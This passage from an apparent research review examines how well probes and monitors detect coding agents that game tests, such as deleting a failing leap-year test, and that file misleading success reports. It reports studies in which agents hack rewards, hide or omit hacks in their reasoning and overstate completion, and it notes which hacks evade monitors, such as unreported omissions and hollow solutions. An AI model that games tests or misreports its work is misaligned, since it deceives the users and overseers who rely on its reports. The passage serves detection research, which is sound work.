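The honest solution scores higher in only one of the nine possible pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11, for correctness and 8/9, or 0.89, for passing. The two add up to exactly 1 only because every program here is either correct or passing and never both, whereas in ordinary projects some programs are both. A researcher who looked only at the AUROC for correctness might conclude that the agent had concealed its knowledge of the bug, when the probe may have been predicting test results. Adding some labelled runs with contradictory tests to the training data would make the two labels differ.

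Staged lies have a similar flaw. In the instruction-pair method, the label records whether the model received an instruction to deceive. Jayabahu calculates how often that label agrees with whether the model actually lied. If the model lies at a rate dₕ when told to be honest and d_d when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, the agreement is

½[(1 − dₕ) + d_d]

on questions where the instructions call for different answers. A perfectly obedient model gives an agreement of 1, and the two labels become indistinguishable. In a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value at all, so none of them could be a lie in the game. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received. In the leap-year run there is no such instruction, so a probe that had learned mainly to detect one would have nothing to find. Von Klinski and colleagues draw a related distinction: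 several probes that their developers present as deception probes have training data that really teaches them to detect lies.

### Elicited hacks and hacks learned in training

Detectors trained on hacks don't have to generalize from lying to cheating. But most of their training examples were elicited by prompts, and the prompts can affect those examples too.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that hacking can depend closely on the prompt. During reinforcement learning, a sentence in the prompt told two Qwen models that they could override the function that checked their answers. Both models learned to override it almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, the hacking nearly disappeared. A probe trained to separate runs with the sentence from runs without it could score very well by detecting the sentence rather than the hacking.

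*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports a similar split, using a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen models used the others more often only when the prompt explicitly asked for hacks. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily. So for some models, skill at hacking on request is a poor guide to whether they will hack unasked, and results from one model family may not hold for another.

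*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments that use prompts or fine-tuning to induce reward hacking, because these methods may affect how well the results transfer to new environments. The paper introduces three environments in which hacks emerge during training without such prompts or fine-tuning.

For probes, the evidence so far is better than these warnings might suggest. Jiang and colleagues applied their detectors to held-out runs whose prompts no longer permitted shortcuts and got AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. They also used the probe as a penalty in reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probe remained accurate as training changed the model.

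The design probably explains some of this success. In *HACKTRACE*, hacked and honest attempts at a problem come from the same prompt, so a detector can't tell them apart by recognising the prompt. An elicited hack also shares most features with an unprompted one, because the agent actually empties the test file or hard-codes the answers. A staged lie is a weaker substitute for a real one if the model is only playing a role. But *HACKTRACE* mostly studies one 8-billion-parameter model writing short programs, and the hacks in the new runs belong to families that the probe was trained on.

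Evidence for monitors that read text is less specific. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on hacks from several datasets and tested it on one they had left out. Fine-tuning improved the average AUROC for five of the six datasets. The benchmark combines elicited and unprompted hacks, so this is evidence of transfer between datasets, but not specifically from elicited to unprompted hacks. Because the benchmark records how each hack arose, someone could train a monitor on the elicited hacks alone and test it on the rest.

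Differences between staged and real hacks matter less for a monitor that was not trained on hacks. METR's monitors, for instance, used a general prompt and didn't depend on staged examples. But an operator who uses elicited hacks to choose a monitor's prompt or threshold can still end up with one that works poorly on real hacks.

### An experiment that would settle it

No experiment has yet compared a staged-lie probe, an elicited-hack probe and a probe trained on unprompted hacks on the same set of real hacks. Such an experiment could start with an open model and an environment where test manipulation emerges during reinforcement learning. The model would have to write a closing message to a user after each attempt, so that it concealed some hacks and disclosed others. Each problem would also need honest successes and honest failures from the same version of the model that produced the hacks.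 If the versions differed, a probe could score well just by detecting how far training had gone.

The researchers would freeze the first two probes before collecting the runs, then train the third on hacks from half of the problems and score all three on the other half. The scores should come from the tokens of the test edit, before the agent has written anything to the user. A text classifier given the same tokens would show how much of the result depends on activations.

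| Staged-lie probe | Probe trained on unprompted hacks | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Test manipulation activates much of what the deception probe learned |
| Near 0.5 | High | The information is present, but staged lies teach the wrong direction |
| Well below 0.5 | High | The probe may be tracking another label, such as obedience or passing the tests |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither probe can separate hacks from honest work at that point |

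A high score for the staged-lie probe would still need a check on the disclosed hacks. If the score rose just as much before an edit the agent later disclosed, the probe would be responding to the manipulation itself rather than to a plan to conceal it. Training on the unprompted hacks and testing on staged lies would also be useful, because transfer in one direction need not imply transfer in the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses this two-way design for lies.

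The experiment would need a fair number of hacks. With 400 hacks in the test set, a catch rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Setting a threshold at a 1% false positive rate would take several thousand honest runs, because 1,000 runs would produce only about 10 false alarms.

Researchers should be able to get enough real examples of test manipulation. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode problems, with more than 19.3 million attempts and a record of the hacks detected among them, and a release of the data is planned. Researchers would also need the version of the model that wrote each hack, because feeding the text to a different model would repeat the weakness of the August test. They could also train their own models. The *SimHack* runs took about 9,000 GPU hours in total, or roughly 28 GPU hours each.

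## How much detection depends on the model's written reasoning

Monitors that read text don't need staged lies to learn from, but they may rely too much on what the agent writes about its actions. The leap-year agent wrote in its reasoning that removing the test would give a clean run, and then removed it. A monitor that flags this run may have detected the deletion itself or only the sentence announcing it. If it detected only the sentence, it would miss an agent that deletes the test without comment.

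Studies from 2025 disagree about how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. In March, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to the reasoning can catch far more reward hacking in coding than one that sees only actions and outputs. In October, METR found that access to reasoning made little difference to detecting hacks. METR suspects this is because an attempted hack has to appear in something the agent outputs, such as its code.

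### Terminal Wrench with the reasoning removed

The largest test is in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 331 command-line tasks, ranging from system administration to machine learning. All the hacks came from agents that were prompted to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the task as intended. For comparison, the dataset includes 2,352 honest runs by agents that never received this prompt.

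The researchers used three versions of each hack's transcript. The original is the full transcript. For the sanitized version, a language model rewrote the agent's messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking but left the commands unchanged. The stripped version has only the tool calls and their results. GPT-5.4 then gave each version a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Version of the hacks | Mean score | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% FPR |
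|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.968 | 82% |
| Sanitized | 0.91 | 0.947 | 62% |
| Stripped | 0.82 | 0.917 | 44% |

Removing all of the agent's commentary lowers AUC only slightly, but it sharply reduces the catch rate, as the number of missed hacks rises from about 640 to about 2,030.

The two measures disagree because AUC averages the catch rate over every false positive rate f:

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

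AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, but an operator who can accept 5% false alarms uses only the rates from 0 to 5%. Suppose every hack scores higher than 96% of honest runs. The AUC is 0.96, and the monitor catches every hack at a 5% false positive rate, since only 4% of honest runs score higher. If removing the reasoning lowers the scores until each hack outscores only 90% of honest runs, the AUC is still 0.90, but the monitor catches no hacks at a 5% false positive rate, because 10% of honest runs score higher.

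Something similar happened in Terminal Wrench. Honest runs averaged 0.18 and stripped hacks averaged 0.82, but the threshold depends on the most suspicious honest runs. Because 56% of the stripped hacks fell below the threshold despite their 0.82 average, it must have been at least 0.68.

The drop from 82% to 44% probably overstates the value of the reasoning, because the original transcripts also included the prompt that told the agent to hack, which the judge could read. The sanitized and stripped versions both omit that prompt, and the drop between them is smaller, from 62% to 44%. This smaller drop may understate the value of the reasoning, because sanitizing had already removed the plainest admissions from it.

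Another problem is that the honest runs evidently kept their commentary when the hacks lost theirs, since the honest runs' mean score is the same to four decimal places in all three conditions. GPT-5.4 may rate runs without explanations as more suspicious than runs with them, or less. Either tendency would change the catch rate, but its effect can't be identified when commentary is removed only from the hacks.

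The effect also varied by agent. The AUC on stripped hacks was 0.88 for Gemini, 0.93 for Opus and 0.95 for GPT-5.4. Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models' hacks are easier to see in their actions, although GPT-5.4 was judging its own runs as well as the other agents'.

### A detector that leaned on the explanation

A much cheaper detector's performance dropped far more without the reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a text encoder with 14 million parameters on Terminal Wrench transcripts. The encoder turns each transcript into a list of 128 numbers, and a logistic regression on that list predicts whether the run contains a hack. By their rough estimate, this costs about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as using GPT-5.4.

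The classifier is a linear probe on a separate encoder model's representation of the finished transcript, not on the agent's activations. The encoder receives the transcript as text, so it has no access to anything the agent computed but didn't write down. The result is therefore evidence about monitors and doesn't show whether a hack or deception probe needs written reasoning.

| Encoder | Input at test time | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% FPR |
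|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with reasoning | Full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Trained with reasoning | Reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| Trained without reasoning | Reasoning removed | 0.763 | 23% |

The score fell to 0.621 partly because that encoder had never seen a transcript without reasoning during training. The encoder trained without reasoning did better, but still far worse than the 0.917 that GPT-5.4 reached on stripped transcripts. The test sets weren't identical, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the commands contain a lot of evidence that a small encoder can't extract. Recognising a hack from commands alone requires working out what the code does, which takes more skill than recognising an agent talking about a shortcut.

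The commands-only encoder mostly learned to detect commands that searched for the task's checking scripts. In a sample of 500 runs with 167 hacks, it caught 74. The encoder with access to reasoning caught 143, including 67 of those 74. Using both encoders would have caught the other 7 but added 43 false alarms.

The sanitized transcripts may have made the reasoning look more useful than it is. Belenky and colleagues had a language model check them, and it flagged 34% for still mentioning that the agent had been assigned to hack. They removed those runs, but a language model had rewritten the agent's messages only in the hacked runs, so the encoder could have learned to recognise the rewriting. Deleting the messages would remove that clue together with the reasoning.

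### Tampering and missing work

An average over all hacks can also hide large differences between kinds of hack. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) took the hacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced in Terminal Wrench and dropped those in which a command named the exploit, leaving 1,095 of 1,495. They called a hack reasoning-dependent if GPT-5.4 nano caught it from the full transcript and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it when reading the actions alone. 251 hacks (23%) met this definition, and they counted the other 77% as visible from the actions.

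The share was 34% (198 of 580) for hacks in which the agent skipped some or all of the work, but 9% (41 of 478) for tampering, such as replacing a system program or faking a measurement.

The difference makes sense because tampering adds something to the transcript that has no place in an honest solution. When an agent skips work, a monitor has to know what the task required before it can notice that something is missing. If the leap-year user had also asked for a function that rejects impossible dates, and the tests tried only valid ones, an agent could pass them with a function that accepts everything. The command that saves this function would look like any other edit, and the clearest sign of a hack might be a remark in the reasoning that the tests never try a bad date.

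Deleting or editing a test is tampering, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Either figure could apply to special-casing. A list of expected answers copied into the program is easy to spot, but code that handles only the tested cases may look like an unfinished attempt.

These percentages depend on the monitors as much as on the hacks. The reasoning-dependent share ranged from 10% to 44% when Shiromani and Richter changed which model read the actions and how many false alarms it could raise. Their definition also compares two different models, so some hacks may count as reasoning-dependent only because Sonnet and GPT-5.4 nano make different mistakes. They also excluded runs with commands that name an exploit, although such commands are a form of confession too. If they had kept those runs and counted them as visible from the actions, the 251 hacks would be 17% of the total.

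### When the reasoning leaves the hack out

All this assumes that the reasoning contains useful information about the hack. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that it often doesn't. They trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In the coding task, the prompt asked for a correct program, but the model earned the reward only if its program passed some but not all of ten tests. Control models received the correct reward for the same prompts.

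The monitor GPT-5.6 Luna saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. It flagged only 18% of the hacks, averaged over all models and tasks. On the length task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

The monitor did catch coding hacks when the reasoning was long enough to include a draft of the program, because it could look for the error in the draft. So even a monitor that saw only the reasoning was partly checking code. Replacing the older GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised scores by an average of only 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching hacks and not flagging honest runs.

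The study shows that training can produce a hack without any reasoning about it, even when nobody penalises the model for mentioning the hack. The 18% does not estimate what a normal monitor would miss, because anyone could catch these hacks by counting the words in the answer or running the program and finding the failed test. The coding hack is also unusual, since the model had to write a partly wrong program rather than tamper with a test.

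The silence is at least partly reversible. Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training with that description in half the prompts, while teaching the model to respond as if the description were absent. The monitor's catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, and some coding models wrote that they needed to produce a buggy solution. The monitor also flagged more runs that weren't hacks, including some by correctly trained models.

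The hacks in Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, are closer to test manipulation. The researchers, mostly at Meta, trained four small open models on programming-contest problems whose test framework could be subverted in three known ways, such as ending the tests early with a success code. A run counted as a hack only if a program found one of the three tricks in the code, the ordinary tests passed, and a stricter checker failed the solution. This label doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, so the researchers could examine the reasoning separately.

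Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each model's reasoning mentioned the hack, omitted it, or misdescribed it as legitimate or as a precaution. Both Qwen models omitted or misdescribed about 30% of their hacks, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did so for nearly all of theirs. Omission was much more common than misdescription, which occurred especially when the prompt prohibited hacking. One Qwen model could correctly identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

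Training never rewarded these models for concealment, and a small model that writes only a few lines of reasoning may leave out a lot without trying to hide anything. Either way, a monitor that relies on the reasoning can't see what was left out. A simple program did find every one of these hacks in the code, but that is true by definition. The program could miss others, and it didn't look for hard-coded test answers, which the Qwen models also wrote.

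A monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning can still read the justifications the agent gives elsewhere. Hu and colleagues passed hacked code along chains of agents, each using the previous agent's work as a reference. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the justifications for one hack became more frequent and more persuasive as the code passed down the chain. An action monitor would read those justifications too, and the monitors tested on TRACE tended to accept an agent's excuses.

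### Strong monitors on unprompted hacks

The best evidence on test manipulation comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), although the experiment was designed to test whether a model trained to follow written principles would keep to them when later training rewarded breaking them. The researchers taught the small open model gpt-oss-20b five rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacks. It learned to hack anyway, as did the original model.

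The measurement used ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task. The prompt told the agents to stop and report any faulty tests, so it did not invite hacks. Three Claude models monitored the agents, with the agents' reasoning either shown or hidden. Each monitor's threshold allowed a 2% false positive rate, stricter than the 5% used in Terminal Wrench.

Showing the reasoning to the two stronger monitors, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, made no difference. Showing it to the smallest, Haiku 4.5, raised the catch rate on short programming problems and lowered it on bug fixes in real projects. With the reasoning hidden, Haiku caught 86% of the original model's hacks on the short problems but only 61% of hacks by the models trained on the rules.

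All three monitors also caught fewer of the rule-trained models' hacks on the bug fixes. On the 70 tasks that every model hacked, the monitors caught each model's hacks about equally often, so the gap came mostly from which tasks the models had hacked rather than from more innocent-sounding explanations. Some tasks make a hack hard to recognise whichever model writes it, and for Sonnet and Opus the reasoning didn't help with those either.

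The comparison covers 1,286 hacks, many more than MALT's 103, but its thresholds are less reliable than one would expect from a sample that large. The researchers set them using 187 honest runs for the short problems and 596 for the bug fixes. At a 2% false positive rate, the thresholds depend on about 4 of the short-problem runs and 12 of the bug-fix runs.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the kinds of hack explain much of the conflict. Tampering, which strong monitors can usually recognise from the actions, is common in MALT and ImpossibleBench. In Terminal Wrench, the largest category is hollow solutions that pass the tests without doing any real work (2,243 of 3,632 hacks). Even if detection depended on reasoning for 9% of MALT's hacks, as it did for tampering in Terminal Wrench, that would be only about nine runs. METR could easily have missed such a difference, especially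 since it found some of its hacks by searching for telltale words.

The monitor's strength also matters. Seeing the coding agent's reasoning made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 as monitors on ImpossibleBench and had mixed effects on Haiku 4.5, while Belenky and colleagues' encoder depended on it almost entirely. Baker and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as their monitor, which is weak by current standards, so their result may partly reflect how poorly it read code. But strength isn't sufficient, since GPT-5.4 still performed much worse when the reasoning was removed from transcripts.

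A strict threshold can turn a small drop in scores into many missed hacks, but only if those hacks already scored close to the threshold. If a hack gets a near-maximum score from the code alone, hiding the reasoning doesn't affect whether it is caught at 5% or 2%. This is probably why Khursheed and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning had no effect on their stronger monitors, even at a stricter setting than the one where GPT-5.4 caught half as many hacks.

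The studies also removed different text. METR removed reasoning traces, the private thinking that some models produce before they act. Bercovich and colleagues blanked every message the agent wrote between commands, which could include a plain announcement of a shortcut. They had also told their agents to find a shortcut, so those agents had more reason to discuss it than agents that hack unasked.

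Together, the studies suggest that a strong monitor mostly detects test tampering directly, while a weak one may depend heavily on the agent's account. When the agent only pretends to do work, even a good monitor seems to get much of its evidence from what the agent wrote.

### A weakening source of evidence

Reasoning may also become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks this when it tests frontier models before release. In its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the institute says that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than it expected.

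OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It bases this on two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains. Reasoning without writing improves with base models that predict text better and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over written reasoning.

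A model that no longer needs to write out its plan still has to issue the command that deletes `test_leap_day`, and a monitor can see that command. Losing the written reasoning would matter more when the command looks innocent, or when someone is trying to work out afterwards whether an agent deleted a test to manipulate the results or because it thought the test was obsolete.

### Scoring the same runs twice

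One missing check is to strip the commentary from Terminal Wrench's 2,352 honest runs, have GPT-5.4 score them again, and reset the threshold. This would cost about $24 at the rough price of one cent per transcript that Belenky and colleagues give. If the catch rate on stripped hacks then rose well above 44%, much of the reported loss would come from comparing stripped hacks with honest runs that still had their commentary.

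A fuller test would use unprompted hacks, such as those learned in reinforcement learning, and sort them into deleted or edited tests, special-cased code, and unfinished work before any monitor scored them. A weak monitor and a strong one would each score every run with and without the reasoning, with separate thresholds set at false positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. Another version would also hide the agent's other messages and code comments, to separate the effect of private reasoning from that of everything else the agent writes.

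Because both scores come from the same run, the useful numbers are b, the hacks caught only with the reasoning, and c, the hacks caught only without it. For n hacks, the net gain from reasoning and its approximate standard error are

gain = (b − c) / n

error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In 400 runs with deleted or edited tests, b = 60 and c = 20 would mean a gain of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the gain for a strong monitor stayed near zero on these runs at every threshold, the monitor would be detecting the manipulation itself. A large b would mean that the monitor had relied on the agent's account, and a large c that the account had led it to miss manipulation it would otherwise have flagged.

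## Whether detectors catch the misleading report as well as the hack

A monitor can find the deletion of `test_leap_day` without reading the agent's final report. To recognize that the report is misleading, a detector has to compare it with what the agent had seen and done by then, because "I fixed the leap-year bug" would be accurate after a run where the agent had fixed it. Most of the detectors described so far were scored only on whether they found the hack, so those scores don't show whether they also catch misleading reports.

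### Checking a report against the run

Like Transluce's judge, other checkers check each claim in the report against the transcript. In the leap-year report, "all tests pass" agrees with the last test output, but "I fixed the bug" conflicts with three earlier test runs in which the rewritten date function failed. The checker also has to check for omissions, which is harder because no sentence in the report mentions the deletion.

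Whether a false report shows concealment also depends on when the agent learned the truth. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and its rules assign a turn to everything an agent learns. The model writes a whole message before any code in that message runs, so the output of code from turn 9 counts as known only from turn 10. If the agent claims success in the same message that launches the tests, a test failure can prove that the claim was false but not that the agent was hiding anything.

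In a pilot of 40 runs, *Truthgate* found five in which Claude Sonnet 5.5's first command wrote both the program and a report saying that the tests passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed, and the agent rewrote all five reports honestly. Under the AgentDecept rules, a correction like this clears the agent. A language-model judge that reviewed the runs flagged none of the five.

### What counts as misleading

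*DecepEval* counts a report as deceptive only if there is evidence that the agent knew of a problem and the report could mislead a reader about what to do next. A change to a test counts as deception only if it weakens a check that the task required and the report hides or misdescribes the change. An agent that deletes `test_leap_day` and says so has hacked the task, but its report is classified as honest.

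AgentDecept has three labels for misleading events. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem the agent knew of, and concealment is leaving a known, important fact out of a report that sounds complete. The judge tries the labels in that order and gives each event only one. If an agent says it imported ten files when it imported eight, the judge labels this a falsification and does not also label the two unreported failures as concealment.

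Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, rerun a benchmark's own grader on the files the agent saved. If the agent claimed success and the grader confirms a failure, they record a false claim. They call such a claim a lie, but say the check can't show whether the agent knew it was false.

Applied to versions of the leap-year run, these rules should give the following verdicts.

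| What the agent does | DecepEval | AgentDecept | Trust Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test and reports the bug fixed | Deceptive | Falsification | False claim, if the grader has its own copy of the test |
| Deletes the test and reports only that all tests pass | Deceptive | Concealment | False claim, if the grader has its own copy of the test |
| Deletes the test and says so | Honest | Honest | No false claim |
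| Keeps every test and reports success, but a hidden test fails | Ordinary error | Honest | False claim |

A detector trained on DecepEval's labels would learn to treat a disclosed test deletion as honest. That is correct for judging reports, but the detector would miss hacks that the agent disclosed. A detector trained on the Trust Layer's labels would learn to flag honest mistakes.

The condition in the last column matters greatly for test manipulation. If the grader runs whatever test files the agent left behind, the deletion makes the work pass again, and the agent's claim of success is true. Sediqin and colleagues' separate check for hacking traces where the values in an answer came from, but it doesn't cover code written only to pass tests. When they planted correct answers in clean runs, the check flagged 36 of the 38 answers with no visible source but only 2 of the 45 written by executed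 code. A successful, concealed test hack could therefore go undetected by both checks.

The choice of rule, task and judge can greatly change how often a model is found to deceive. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports among 472 judged runs in AgentDecept, even though the benchmark puts agents under pressure. On DecepEval's coding tasks, it deceived in 20% of runs under neutral instructions and in 64% when the prompt added pressure, a reward, an opportunity or a conflict. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 reported success in 16 of its 34 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

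Reports that omit information without saying anything false, such as one that leaves out a deleted test, seem to be the hardest to label. DecepEval's judge agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled runs. Most of the disagreements involved such omissions, to which the judge was more sensitive than the reviewers were.

### How common misleading reports are

In the Transluce study of 8,600 real sessions, Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat and 0.1% of those from Transluce's own staff. "Severe" means the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

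Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also drew on SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and found a far higher rate. Of the 435 reports they sampled, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work, and 100 contained two or more. The gap between 1.8% and 37% probably comes mostly from the threshold for counting a report. A report with about six checkable claims counts toward the 37% if one of them goes beyond the evidence, however small the consequences. Yang and colleagues caution that their figure describes their sample and not the whole collection.

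To find out what agents misreport, one study collected cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. The study classified 339 such claims, some in more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported quantities, actions or check results | 45 | 13.3% |
| Wrong or unproven technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
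| Evidence credited to the wrong file, version or source | 28 | 8.3% |

Most of these reports followed real work, as in two cases where the agent had not tampered with a test. In one, the agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every database command it was given because each began with a comment. In the other, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked (236) and reported "All clean", though the line showed only that the check had run.

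*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found the same separation in 504 steps of work by four coding agents. A screen for tampering found no added skip markers and no case where the agent's version passed while the project's original tests failed, but comparing final messages with hidden tests revealed confirmed over-claims. One agent reported that it had implemented both requested functions, although its code passed no hidden test. The report was partly honest, since it also admitted that the agent's own tests were failing because a package was missing. The agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests, so an alarm on every test edit would have been useless.

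The rates of false reports and hacks also vary separately from model to model. On 97 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer without any traceable computation in 14 runs and falsely claimed completion in 55. GPT-5.6 Sol gave such an answer in 49 runs and falsely claimed completion in 40. A detector of false claims would therefore rank Sonnet as the worse model, even though GPT-5.6 Sol hacked much more often.

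Newer versions seem to report their failures more honestly. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 reported 47% of its failed runs as successes, while Opus 5.5 reported 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 63% of its failed runs as successes, while GPT-6.1 Sol reported 31%. Each model had only 20 to 51 failed runs, which is enough to show a clear improvement for the GPT pair but only to suggest one for the Claude pair.

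### A monitor that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues built a monitor for this task, FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the transcript up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint. The model finds the checkable claims and compares each with the transcript, using the kinds of misreporting in the table above as a guide. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant excerpts and a reason.

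The baseline gave the same model the same material but just asked it to find any unfaithful claims in the report. Both methods were scored on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Macro F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

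FaithDetector improved macro F1 over the baseline by 12.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 15.5. The comparison can't separate the effects of the guide and the claim-by-claim procedure, because FaithDetector had both and the baseline had neither.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline didn't. But FaithDetector was too strict about a claim that an installation command had created a particular file. The file was missing before the command ran, the command succeeded, and it normally creates that file, but FaithDetector still required the agent to confirm that the file was there.

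These results are much better than those in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that claim completion when the state of the system shows otherwise. According to Sediqin and colleagues, no judge in that study exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The judges relied on the agent's confident tone and, on app-based tasks, treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success. Checking claims one at a time may prevent this, because a confident summary doesn't supply evidence for any particular claim. But FaithDetector also uses a very strong model, and even its baseline did fairly well.

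FaithDetector may not do as well on concealed test manipulation. Its guide comes from claims that users noticed and challenged, and a user who never learns about a deleted test can't challenge the report. All of its categories describe something the agent wrote, so none covers an omission. It would probably flag "I fixed the leap-year bug" as overstated success, but if the agent reports only "all tests pass", the record supports the one claim it can check. Yang and colleagues recognise a related danger in training, where an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to say less. They also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and that estimating what it misses would require reviewing claims nobody extracted.

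### What probes have caught

AgentDecept includes one of the few tests of probes on reports that an agent wrote after real tool use. Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and used the highest token score in each run as the run's score. On runs by Google's Gemini, the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. Flagging a run when any of the three probes fired gave an AUROC of 0.943.

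The catch rates were less impressive. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the falsification probe caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims. It caught 56.8% at a 2% false alarm rate and all of them at 5%. The combined detector caught 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% at the same rates. It probably did worse because it uses three probes, and each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false alarm rate the same.

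The catches are counted per run, but the false alarms are counted per turn, and a run has many turns. If a probe wrongly flags a share f of neutral turns, and its mistakes on different turns are independent, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm after n turns is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Runs in AgentDecept averaged 16 turns. At f = 0.05, the formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56, so the threshold that catches every false report would also flag about 56% of clean runs.

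| False alarms per neutral turn | False reports caught (of 37) | Clean 16-turn runs flagged, if turns are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 15% |
| 2% | 21 | 28% |
| 5% | 37 | 56% |

To flag only 5% of clean runs, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.3% per turn, stricter than any of these settings.

Assuming that false alarms are independent may be too pessimistic, and we can check this against the AUROC. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 16 of the 37 false reports (43%), so any clean run it flagged must have scored higher than all 16. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, only 2.1% of the pairs of a false report and a clean run are in the wrong order, so the probe can have flagged at most 0.021 / 0.43, or about 5%, of the clean runs. That is far below the 28% expected under independence, which suggests that the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs. At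 the 5% setting, the probe missed no false reports, so we can't calculate a limit this way, and the 56% expected under independence remains possible.

FaithDetector has a milder version of this problem because its 2.2% false alarm rate is per claim. With about six claims per report, about 12% of completely faithful reports would get at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

The results provide little evidence about test manipulation. The tasks are everyday office and household errands, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, with no test suite to tamper with. The probes also read the wrong model for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues fed the finished Gemini transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations, so the probes had no access to anything Gemini computed but didn't write down. Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied the labels by reading the same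 transcripts, so the experiment tests how well a low-compute probe can reproduce a text monitor's verdicts.

Concealment is barely tested. The combined detector had 39 positive runs, two more than the falsification probe. The training data for concealment and equivocation included synthetic dialogues because real examples were scarce. Across the nine models in the benchmark, 343 of the 414 cases with an agreed label were falsifications, 69 concealments and 2 equivocations. This imbalance comes partly from the labelling order, which counts any event with an explicit false statement as falsification.

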